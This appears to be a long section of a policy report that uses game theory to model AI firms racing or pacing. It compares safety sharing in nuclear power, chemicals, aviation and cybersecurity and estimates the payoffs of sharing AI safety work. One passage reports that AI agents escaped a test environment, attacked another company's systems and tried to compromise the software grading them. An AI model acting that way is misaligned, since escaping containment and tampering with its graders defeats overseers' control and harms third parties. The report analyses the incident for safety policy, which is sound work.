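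More danger therefore makes cooperation easier, provided the firms know about it. Faster safety progress also helps. At g=0.8 the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is the only equilibrium. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from safety, racing remains an equilibrium when the rise is slow enough, even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

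### Why slowing alone fails

Suppose that firm A is exactly at the safety threshold and firm B is 0.1 behind. If A slows to the speed of safety while B races, B catches up after 0.2 time units. During that time A's own progress raises its profit exactly as fast as B's progress lowers it, so A's profit stays flat, and there is no danger. If B then keeps racing and A joins it, A's total is

(1−e^(−0.6))/3 + e^(−0.6) × 0.3448 = 0.3396

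A would have got 0.3448 by racing from the start. It bought a short period of safety and paid for it with its lead.

If B had paced after catching up, the last figure in the sum would have been 0.4, and A's total would have been 0.370. By slowing down, A therefore risks about 0.005 to gain about 0.025, so it should slow down if it thinks B is at least 17% likely to pace after catching up. A gives up more by waiting when its lead is longer. Once A is about 0.29 ahead, it does better to race forever than to wait, even if it is certain that B would pace, so a leader that has just pulled far ahead is a poor candidate to slow down first.

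A firm that starts level with a racing rival is in a worse position. If it slows down, its rival sets the frontier, so the firm earns less without reducing the danger. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing forever against a firm that races forever is worth 0.256.

Racing forever against a firm that paces forever is worth 1/2.4 = 0.417. In the notation of the two-firm example, R = 0.400, T = 0.417, P = 0.345 and S = 0.256, so these payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. The game becomes a stag hunt only because each firm can see what the other does and change its speed.

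This is the main advance on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). In that model, AI developers choose once how much safety to give up for speed. They can't watch or respond to one another, so no developer holds back because of how a rival might respond. Later models added uncertainty about rivals' abilities and the chance to learn by waiting.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the loss from a disaster as part of every player's payoff, so that it cancels out of their decisions and leaves only the fear of coming second. This is right for a firm that can't affect the danger, such as one trailing a racing leader, but a leader can affect it by slowing down, and then the loss no longer cancels. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that choose between racing and pausing, neither sure how the technology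 will turn out, and looks for the conditions under which a pause serves a state's own interest.

### How long a rival's progress can stay hidden

A company may use a new model internally for months before the public sees it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Only deployed capabilities earn profits, create danger and become visible to the rival.

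Suppose both firms plan to pace and to race for good once they see that the other has departed from the plan. If A secretly races, B keeps pacing for L time units, and A builds up a lead of (1−g)L. B then races too, but it never recovers the lost ground. A's profit grows at 1.5 until B responds and at 1 afterwards. With a constant hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth

(1−e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9

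Pacing is worth 0.4. The two are equal when e^(−2.4L)=0.232, which gives L=0.61. Pacing can be an equilibrium at any delay up to this length, but not at longer delays. When L=0.61, A has a lead of 0.3 by the time B finds out, and A's profit from then on is about 36% higher than if B had raced from the start.

When the hazard is higher, pacing can remain an equilibrium with a longer delay before a firm's racing is noticed. The longest such delay is 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, 0.20 at 0.7 and 0.35 at 0.8. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing is an equilibrium at any delay, because a firm wouldn't want to race even if nobody ever noticed.

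The length of these delays in calendar time depends on how heavily firms discount the future. With r=3, a time unit of one year would mean firms value next year's money at 5% of today's. If they discount at 30% a year instead, the unit is ten years, the limit is about six years, and the hazard is 9% a year. The figures illustrate the mechanism, but a regulator couldn't use them to set an inspection schedule.

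As in the repeated game, a delay short enough to make cooperation an equilibrium may still be too long for a cautious firm. Let each firm choose between racing from the start and pacing until it sees the other race. At a hazard of 0.9 the same formulas give a full set of payoffs for each delay:

| Delay | R | T | P | S | Critical belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.400 | 0.353 | 0.345 | 0.329 | 25% |
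| 0.10 | 0.400 | 0.360 | 0.345 | 0.316 | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.377 | 0.345 | 0.290 | 71% |
| 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.345 | 0.275 | 87% |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.265 | 100% |

At a delay of 0.25 time units, a firm needs 71% confidence, the same as in the two-firm example. Pacing is risk-dominant only at delays below about 0.13 time units, roughly a fifth of the longest delay at which pacing is an equilibrium.

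Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal progress. A firm that is pacing honestly would want this, because its rival's main reason to race is the suspicion that the firm isn't pacing. But shorter delays never remove the racing equilibrium, because both firms race if each expects the other to race whatever it sees.

### The firms' losses and everyone else's

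In this model, a disaster costs each firm only its own future profits. At a hazard of 0.9, that loss is enough to make pacing better for both firms, so their shared interest matches the public's and the obstacle is mistrust. At a hazard of 0.3, the firms' shared interest may conflict with the public's.

Suppose a disaster would also do damage worth K to everyone else. At a hazard of 0.3, the two firms are together worth 0.87 if they race and 0.80 if they pace, a difference of 0.07. The expected damage from racing, discounted like the profits, is 0.3K/(3 + 0.3), or K/11. Pacing is therefore better for society once K is above about 0.77, which is less than the two racing firms are worth. The firms would race however large K was, because the damage falls on others.

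Making the firms pay for the damage could change this. If each expected to pay half of K, both would prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing exactly when it is better for society. But a disaster that ends a firm's profits may also leave it unable to pay, so the money would have to come from insurance or funds set aside beforehand. Fudenberg and Koh note that any concern for social losses would make pacing easier to sustain. They leave out customers' gains from faster progress, which would favour racing.

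### When stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a slightly earlier paper, assumes that a firm that stops can never start again. It also assumes that the danger comes from advancing the frontier, so the danger ends when both firms stop, although they keep earning from what they have built.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, competition still pushes them too far, but they eventually stop. With α=2 and β=1 as before, and a hazard equal to the leader's capability, two firms that could agree to stop together would do so at a capability of 1, where the danger starts to outweigh their joint profit growth of α−β. In equilibrium the leader reaches 2, because each firm also counts the profit it takes from the other. This raises the chance of disaster along the way from 39% to 86%.

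The paper then adds slow detection and doubt about whether the rival is a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Better monitoring can do harm in the intermediate case. If a firm will soon find out whether its rival has stopped, it may wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Even faster detection removes the problem, because a firm that stops first learns almost immediately whether its rival has followed. A regulator that can improve monitoring only a little might therefore do better to have the firms stop on an agreed date than to let them watch each other.

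### More firms, uncertain danger and shared safety work

The model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has only two firms. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several AI laboratories, each of which chooses once what share of its computing power to use for making its systems more capable. A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a disaster at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake.

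Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a laboratory accepts it. If the industry decides together, the required reduction is the monthly discount rate, 0.25% in the example. If three laboratories decide separately, each counts only its own third of the danger its speed adds, which raises the requirement to 0.75%. The chance of taking the prize from the others adds another 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3%. The total is 5.0% with two laboratories and 10.6% with four.

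In this example, three racing laboratories go from automated programming to superhuman research in 18 months, with a 75% chance of disaster. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest to make the laboratories race at that speed, so these figures are not forecasts.

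Each laboratory in Gan's model chooses a fixed share and can't respond to the others, so the common rule would not hold as a voluntary pledge. Each would gain by speeding up again, and restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a rule for all. The two-firm model produces the same prisoner's dilemma if neither firm reacts to the other. The disagreement between the papers is largely about how quickly companies can see and respond to one another's moves.

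Gan also finds that the laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published all their capability findings immediately, because nobody could get ahead and each laboratory would fully bear the danger that its research increased. Kapelko, by contrast, expects cooperation on capabilities to speed up a race. Delays, private research and foreign rivals would all weaken Gan's result.

Uncertainty about the hazard makes racing more attractive to firms that maximise average profit. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.3 or 1.5, for an average of 0.9. In the two-firm model, racing is then worth 0.360, the same as at a known hazard of 0.78. Compared with a known hazard of 0.9, firms gain more if the hazard is 0.3 than they lose if it is 1.5, because the race tends to end early at the higher hazard. Disagreement about the hazard is a bigger obstacle to restraint. If firm B is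 convinced that the hazard is 0.3, it races no matter how much it trusts firm A, and A's best response may be to race as well.

In the two-firm model, safety progress comes from outside the firms at speed g, but real firms produce much of it and decide whether to share it. If sharing raised g from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs would fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and at a constant hazard of 0.9 the game would change from a stag hunt to one where pacing is the only equilibrium. Sharing safety work could therefore help firms trust each other about speed. But both firms benefit from a higher g no matter which one does the safety work, so each might leave it to the other. Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't include the decision about whether to do that work.

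### A race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of online participants played rival companies. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 point if both chose safe development and 2 if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player who had gone furthest won 100 points.

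Only the winner risked losing everything earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen unsafe development faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of this loss, depending on the treatment, and fewer unsafe choices lowered the chance in proportion.

If players could choose only between always being safe and always being unsafe, their expected payoffs would depend on the maximum risk, q. Each would get R=59 if both were safe and P=68(1−q) if both were unsafe. If only one were safe, that player would get S=5.4 and the other T=121.6(1−q). Mutual safety is an equilibrium when q is at least 0.515, and mutual unsafe play is one when q is at most 0.921, so between those values this restricted game is a stag hunt. The critical belief, which is how likely a player must think the other is to be safe before safety is the better choice, is 68% at q=0.6 and 3% at q=0.9. At q=0.1 the game is a deadlock, because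 being unsafe is better whatever the other player does, and both players do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe.

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main regressions cover 338. They had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that attitudes to risk would help explain unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at both risk levels. In the 10% treatment, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%.

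The fall in the critical belief from 68% to 3% should have changed behaviour if participants had been unable to change course during the race. But they could, and this removes the safe equilibrium. In a nine-round race with q=0.9, a player who is unsafe once and safe afterwards beats an always-safe rival by half a step, with only a 10% chance of losing everything. That strategy is worth about 99 points, against 59 for mutual safety. Fernández Domingos and Han find that always playing safe is not an equilibrium in any of their treatments once players can copy their rival's last move. The game is a stag hunt only if players can't change course, so the experiment doesn't show that critical beliefs fail to predict behaviour.

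The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to follow their rival. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had just made one. The planned analysis gave a weaker estimate that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among players who had just played safe against a safe rival, being behind was associated with more unsafe play, but the effect was significant in only one version of the main regression. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimate had the opposite sign. The findings were exploratory, and the researchers warn that they may not be causal.

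Copying a rival's last move can spread restraint as easily as risk-taking, and the pacing equilibrium depends on firms doing something similar. Computer players may behave differently. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces the experiment's game, extends it to more than two companies and reports that leading language models play it in more extreme ways than people do.

The danger in the experiment was also private. A player who let the rival win was safe from any setback, so players could protect themselves by falling back. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the disaster hits the trailing firm too, and the only protection is for the leader to slow down.

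## Safety sharing in nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and computer security

A disaster at one company can hurt its rivals because the public and the government may stop trusting the whole industry. Fear of this has led companies in nuclear power, chemicals and aviation to share safety work. In computer security, companies share because attackers use the same methods on one target after another.

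Safety sharing can mean passing on what a company knows or doing the expensive work that a common standard requires of every company. Companies that willingly exchange knowledge may still skimp on that work, so the two kinds of sharing can be different games within the same industry.

| | What companies share | Loss from sharing alone | Gain from withholding | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
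| Nuclear power | Inspectors, grades, lessons from incidents | Small, as utilities competed little | Lower spending on safety | Other utilities and the regulator | Dearer insurance, lost jobs, a shutdown |
| Chemicals | A code of practice and advice on meeting it | The expense of cleaner plants | The code's good name at no expense | At first, each company checked itself | At first, almost nothing |
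| Aviation | Reports of mistakes, flight data | Punishment or bad publicity | An apparently clean record | A body outside the airline | Loss of protection from penalties |
| Computer security | Warnings of attacks, defences | Lawsuits or bad publicity | Free use of others' warnings | Usually nobody | Usually nothing |

### Nuclear power

In March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. By December, the US nuclear industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards, and within a few years INPO was inspecting plants. The utilities had good reason to worry about the least safe among them, since public reaction to this one accident kept the US industry from expanding for three decades.

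*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies. INPO then inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. INPO passed useful lessons to the other plants without naming the plant they came from. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million per reactor.

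Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them each site's grade. About 40% of sites got a 1, the best grade, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

A nuclear utility lost little by telling others about a faulty valve, because regulation limited competition between utilities and sharing alone gave its rivals little advantage. Sharing lessons was therefore an easy stag hunt, perhaps even a harmony game. Maintenance and training were different, because a utility that cut them saved money immediately while others bore part of the added risk.

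Insurance made that saving less attractive. The utilities insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less for sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight. At the time of the Commission's report, no utility had ever left.

Nuclear plant owners also share the cost of harm to the public. A speaker in the U.S. *Senate Hearing 107-666* put the coverage required by the Price-Anderson Act at about $9 billion per accident. Most of it comes from deferred premiums, which reactor owners pay only after an accident, even one at another owner's plant.

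In the tempting variant, a shared accident bill works like a fine for withholding. Suppose a firm that withholds makes its rival more likely to have accidents, and its share of the resulting bills averages 3. T falls from 11 to 8 and P from 6 to 3, so mutual sharing becomes an equilibrium and the critical belief falls to one half. Unlike a fine of 3, the bill doesn't require a regulator to prove who withheld, though a manager may ignore a bill that will probably never come.

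Managers at Philadelphia Electric seem to have done so. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the company's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters, but the plant did not stop until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, eventually ordered a shutdown. An industry panel condemned the company's plan for restarting, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988, more than three years after the first reports.

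*Changing Business as Usual* reports a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s and significantly fewer emergency shutdowns. It is unclear how much of this is due to INPO, because over the same decades the regulator carried out its own inspections and the industry worked hard to standardise designs and operations. There is also no good comparison group, because almost every company in a concentrated industry tends to join such a programme at the same time. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out this general problem in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*.

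Safety spending in nuclear power therefore looks more like a prisoner's dilemma in which sanctions keep utilities cooperating than like a stag hunt. The sanctions probably also made sharing lessons more useful, because utilities had to act on what they learned.

### Chemicals

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful company suffered.

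The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme's six codes, which contain over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

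A member could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation without cleaning up. King and Lenox suggest that the industry's reputation may matter so much to a company as large as Du Pont that taking part is worthwhile whatever the others do. A smaller company has less to lose from a bad reputation that it shares with hundreds of others, so its T may well be above its R. Nash, who compared the environmental codes of US trade associations, notes that a company can benefit from an association's lobbying without joining.

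King and Lenox tested whether members improved faster than non-members. They tracked 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that US plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers to begin with.

Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler analysis they improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies or plants. That stricter test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect.

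Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half. A company could truthfully have reported large reductions under Responsible Care, but non-members made large reductions too. Non-members' reductions sped up after 1990, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that activists and other outsiders may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme. If so, the programme did some good by increasing the pressure on non-members, but not by changing its members.

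Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and accounted more carefully for companies choosing whether to join. They used circumstances at a company's other plants to separate the effect of membership from differences between companies that join and those that don't. For example, a company may join because of political pressure on its plant in New Jersey, which has no direct effect on what its plant in Louisiana emits.

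They found no reduction in pollution per employee attributable to membership, either on average or in any of the groups of plants they examined. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7% to 9% higher than it would have been without membership. The programme would have looked successful from the raw figures alone, because this kind of pollution fell by 11.8% a year among members between 1990 and 2000 and by only 2.6% a year among non-members.

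*Changing Business as Usual* is more favourable to the programme, citing research that credits its success to executives who pressured their less careful counterparts. The emissions data show little sign of that success. But emissions may be a poor guide to accidents, which King and Lenox did not measure because they are rare. A plant's neighbours bear most of the harm from its routine emissions, while an explosion also destroys the company's own property. The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, later estimated that membership did reduce accidents. Preventing accidents may therefore have been closer to a stag hunt, in which companies use good advice because it protects them too, while cutting emissions was a prisoner's dilemma with nothing to enforce cooperation.

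The association began introducing independent certification in 2002. The emissions data in both studies end before then, so they can't show whether certification helped. Certification makes it harder for a company to claim the good name without doing the work, but it lowers T only if a company that fails loses something, such as its membership or its customers.

### Aviation

In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

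United had little to gain from TWA's ignorance. An airline may win a few passengers after a rival's crash, but people who become afraid of flying avoid every airline. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, only 20% of Americans were willing to fly in the 1950s. R is therefore plausibly higher than T between airlines, and the harder problem is getting someone to admit a mistake.

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, may not use the reports to punish anyone, except for accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it still waives the penalty for a pilot who unintentionally broke a rule, reported it within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years.

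A pilot's report helps other crews whether or not anyone else sends one in, so the decision to report is hardly a stag hunt. Most of the benefit goes to strangers, but the system works because the waiver gives the pilot a private reason to report. A pilot who fears that the FAA may have noticed a mistake is better off reporting it, whatever other pilots do.

Employees also need protection from managers who might punish them for reporting hazards. In a survey a few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, 46% of the crew members who responded said that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. If employees withhold safety information from their company, it has little to share with others, even if it is willing.

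Airlines also pool data from their aircraft's flight recorders. One airline may see too few unstable landings at a particular airport to notice a pattern that is obvious in the combined records of twenty airlines. An airline that contributed alone would learn nothing new and might attract bad publicity, so pooling resembles a stag hunt. Two protections raise S by making a lone contribution less risky. Members see their own results and the combined figures but not another airline's results, and the FAA may not use data from an approved monitoring programme to punish an airline or its crews unless the act was criminal or deliberate.

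Flying became far safer before airlines pooled their data in this way. The United States had 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s and four or five by 1991, although the number of flights had grown ten- to twentyfold, so major accidents per flight fell by a factor of at least 28. Jet engines, radar, better training and federal rules all contributed. The confidential reports can explain only part of the later decline, and pooled recorder data, which came after 1991, can't explain any of it. The example of the two crews at Dulles illustrates why sharing should prevent accidents, but we can't infer from it how many accidents sharing has prevented.

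### Computer security

A company that has been attacked can help others by reporting the internet addresses the attacker used or the flaw that let the attacker in. Since the late 1990s, banks, power companies and others have set up centres to exchange such warnings. In a 2003 economic model by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, sharing lets a company reach the same level of security for less money, but without some further incentive each company uses what the others share and shares nothing itself.

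This can happen even if sharing costs nothing. Suppose that two companies, A and B, each need security work worth 10, and that each can use a quarter of whatever work the other does and shares. If both share, each spends 8 and gets the remaining 2 from the other. If only B shares, B has to spend the full 10, while A can use 2.5 of B's work and spends only 7.5. Withholding therefore saves A 0.5 and costs B 2.

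Sharing also has a cost, c, because a company that describes how attackers got in may invite lawsuits, fines and bad publicity. If a company receives warnings whether or not it sends any, the game is a prisoner's dilemma for any c between 0 and 2. Above 2, sharing costs more than it saves, and both companies are better off if neither shares. Legal protection that lowers c makes sharing less unattractive but can't make it the better choice.

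The game changes if only companies that contribute receive anything. A company that withholds then spends 10 whatever its rival does, while one that shares spends 8+c if its rival shares and 10+c if it doesn't. Sharing is the better choice if the company thinks the probability that its rival will share is above c/2, so the game is a stag hunt for any c below 2. If legal protection cuts c from 1.2 to 0.4, this threshold falls from 60% to 20%. Many sharing centres admit any company in the industry that pays a fee, and members can receive information without contributing any. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, requires its members to contribute.

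The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 targets c. It limits companies' liability for sharing warnings and defences, and exempts what they give the government from freedom-of-information requests, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. It also shields competitors who share this information with each other from antitrust claims. But it doesn't require companies to share, or to act on what others share, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*.

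Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, on 30 September 2025. It has since lapsed twice, and Congress has renewed it only for short periods. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that the extension President Trump signed on 3 February 2026 applies retroactively from the original expiry date. That was little help to a company deciding in October 2025 whether to share a warning, because it could not know that the protection would return.

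The Act's current extension runs to 11 December 2026. It came in a stopgap spending law, and negotiators were still discussing the next such law in early December, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a defence bill passed by the House would extend the Act through 2035, but it has stalled in the Senate. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

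Companies can rely less on a guarantee that may expire within weeks. When Congress revived the Act for about two months in late 2025, Cybersecurity Dive noted that companies that had stopped sharing might not resume with another expiry date so close. Each company must also consider whether its rivals' lawyers have told them to stop. A lapse can therefore make a company less confident that others will share, while raising the confidence it needs before sharing itself.

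The case for the Act rests on what sharing makes possible, not on a measured fall in attacks. Industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) say that the Act helps the government spot large campaigns and warn other likely victims, and that the Treasury's new clearinghouse for finding and fixing vulnerabilities depends on it. These groups are lobbying for renewal, but the mechanism they describe is plausible. A count of reported breaches would be a poor test of the Act, because companies that share more also detect and report more.

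### What a regulator adds

A trade association cannot easily punish its own members, because they fund it and sit on its board, and antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors may impose on one another. It may also have aims besides safety. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while lobbying against regulation, and an industry representative told the oil spill commission that the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The nuclear utilities use separate bodies for safety and lobbying.

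INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had the power to close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the commission its own assessments, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox hypothesise that self-regulation may need penalties from outsiders who know enough to judge a company's performance, though their own study covers only one programme.

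Voluntary rules have failed badly where no regulator backed them. After political opposition blocked regulation, US electric utilities managed the toxic ash from their coal plants under a voluntary plan. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee broke and released more than a billion gallons of ash. *Changing Business as Usual* presents this case as a warning, so the case is not a fair sample of voluntary schemes.

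Better evidence comes from companies that work under more than one regulator. Between 2004 and 2009, offshore oil and gas workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Britain had long required operators to demonstrate a complete system for managing safety, while the US industry had resisted a similar rule for years. Differences in weather, equipment and contractors may explain some of the gap, but the companies already knew how to work more safely from their operations in the North Sea.

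## Estimating what AI companies gain and lose by sharing safety work

The argument that AI companies should cooperate on safety goes back to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield. They argued that competition could push companies to take more risk than they would if their rivals were also careful, and they listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is trust that the others will cooperate. The other four, with their equivalents in the two-firm example, are a large gain when everyone cooperates (high R), a small loss from cooperating alone (high S), a small advantage from exploiting a cooperator (low T) and a bad result when nobody cooperates (low P). How far AI companies meet these conditions depends on what they would share.

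### Three quantities to estimate

Nobody outside an AI company can look up its payoffs, but three simpler quantities determine them once P is fixed:

- The free benefit (T−P) is what a company gains from its rival's work without sharing its own.
- The lone loss (P−S) is what it loses by sharing when its rival doesn't, including legal trouble, staff time and any lead it gives away.
- The joint gain is what it gets only when both share, such as results it can compare or patterns that appear only in combined data.

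In the two-firm example, the free benefit is 2, the lone loss is 5 and the joint gain is 7, so R is 6+2+7−5=10. Mutual sharing is an equilibrium if the joint gain exceeds the lone loss. The critical belief is the lone loss divided by the joint gain, or 5/7. The free benefit does not affect either result because a company gets it whether or not it shares. In the tempting variant, the free benefit is 5, the joint gain is 4 and the lone loss is 5, so mutual sharing is not an equilibrium.

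An analyst can estimate these quantities by looking at what the work does and who can use it. If the work also improves a model's capabilities, sharing it gives a rival a better product, which raises both the free benefit and the lone loss. If only companies that contribute can use the work, the free benefit becomes part of the joint gain, and the critical belief in the two-firm example falls from 5/7 to 5/9. The joint gain is also larger if the work becomes more valuable as more companies share.

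### Five kinds of safety work

The numbers below are guesses in the units of the two-firm example, with P always at 6. A company could replace them with figures from its own accounts. "None" marks a prisoner's dilemma.

| Safety work | Free benefit | Joint gain | Lone loss | R, T, P, S | Critical belief if anyone can use it | Critical belief if only contributors can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
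| Incident reports | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7, 8, 6, 4 | None | 67% |
| Test methods | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9, 7, 6, 5 | 33% | 25% |
| Tests of each other's released models | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 50% | 33% |
| Tests of each other's unreleased models | 2 | 5 | 4 | 9, 8, 6, 2 | 80% | 57% |
| Safer training techniques | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8, 10, 6, 3 | None | 60% |
| Security warnings | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9, 8, 6, 5 | 50% | 25% |

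An incident report usually reveals little about how to build a better model, and any company can learn from it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes how about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI in July 2026. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the agents tried to compromise the software that was grading them. After reading this, another company could check whether its own agents can reach the software that grades them, even if it never reports a failure itself.

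Publicity about an incident may hurt the company that had it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited OpenAI's incident as evidence that the industry's safeguards were insufficient. Legal protection that cut the loss from reporting alone from 2 to 0.5 would turn incident reporting into a stag hunt with a critical belief of 50%, but it couldn't keep a company from losing customers.

Test methods are easier to share. If two companies use the same test for dangerous abilities, they can compare results, so the joint gain is large. Test methods overlap somewhat with capability work, because a test that measures a dangerous skill can also show developers how to improve a useful one. A test also stops working if a model trains on its published questions. Companies can reduce both problems by sharing the method and keeping the questions private. The critical belief depends a good deal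 on the guess that the joint gain is 3. If the gain were 1.5, the critical belief would be 67%.

How much a company loses by letting a rival test its model depends mostly on whether the model is already on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had released. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that they may have feared scrutiny from regulators if they had gone further. Commercial secrecy would explain the choice equally well, since a rival can already buy access to a released model, while access to an unreleased one reveals what a company is about to launch. But testing before release is more useful, because the developer can still fix what the testers find.

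A neutral tester can reduce what a company loses if it shares safety work and its competitors don't. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a July 2026 commentary, the US Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute has completed more than 40 evaluations of leading models, many of them before release. A company that gives a government institute early access doesn't have to show its next product to a competitor's engineers.

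Training techniques overlap most with capability. A method that keeps a model within its instructions makes it safer and also more useful to customers, who want a model that does what they ask. Such a method can also prevent delays. Holland & Knight report that after the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on its next model, Astra. A technique that prevented such failures would have saved OpenAI that time, and sharing it would save a rival time too. This gives companies a reason to withhold such techniques, and it raises Kapelko's worry that cooperation could speed up the race.

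AI companies' security warnings resemble those in other industries, but the companies also have to protect their models. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (April 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese attempts to copy their products. Someone who copies from several companies may leave only part of the evidence with each, so the companies should gain jointly by combining their records. But copying also hurts their own profits, so their cooperation against it is weak evidence that they would share work whose benefits go mainly to the public.

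Unlike warnings, tools for finding security flaws also help attackers and are worth money. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives its members exclusive access to Mythos Preview, a model that searches critical infrastructure for vulnerabilities. Members also share technical information with one another. Only contributors take part in this exchange, so outsiders don't directly receive the model or the information.

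Sharing safety work only with contributors turns every row of the table into a stag hunt, but it also keeps useful work from smaller companies and independent researchers. Publication would suit test methods, since their critical belief is already low. A closed exchange may be the only way to get companies to share training techniques.

### Which game is the race itself?

Companies lose more by sharing if they think a small lead could decide the race. Whether they should want to win it is a separate dispute, in which cooperating means pausing or slowing down. Two companies can face a prisoner's dilemma about speed and a stag hunt about test methods at the same time.

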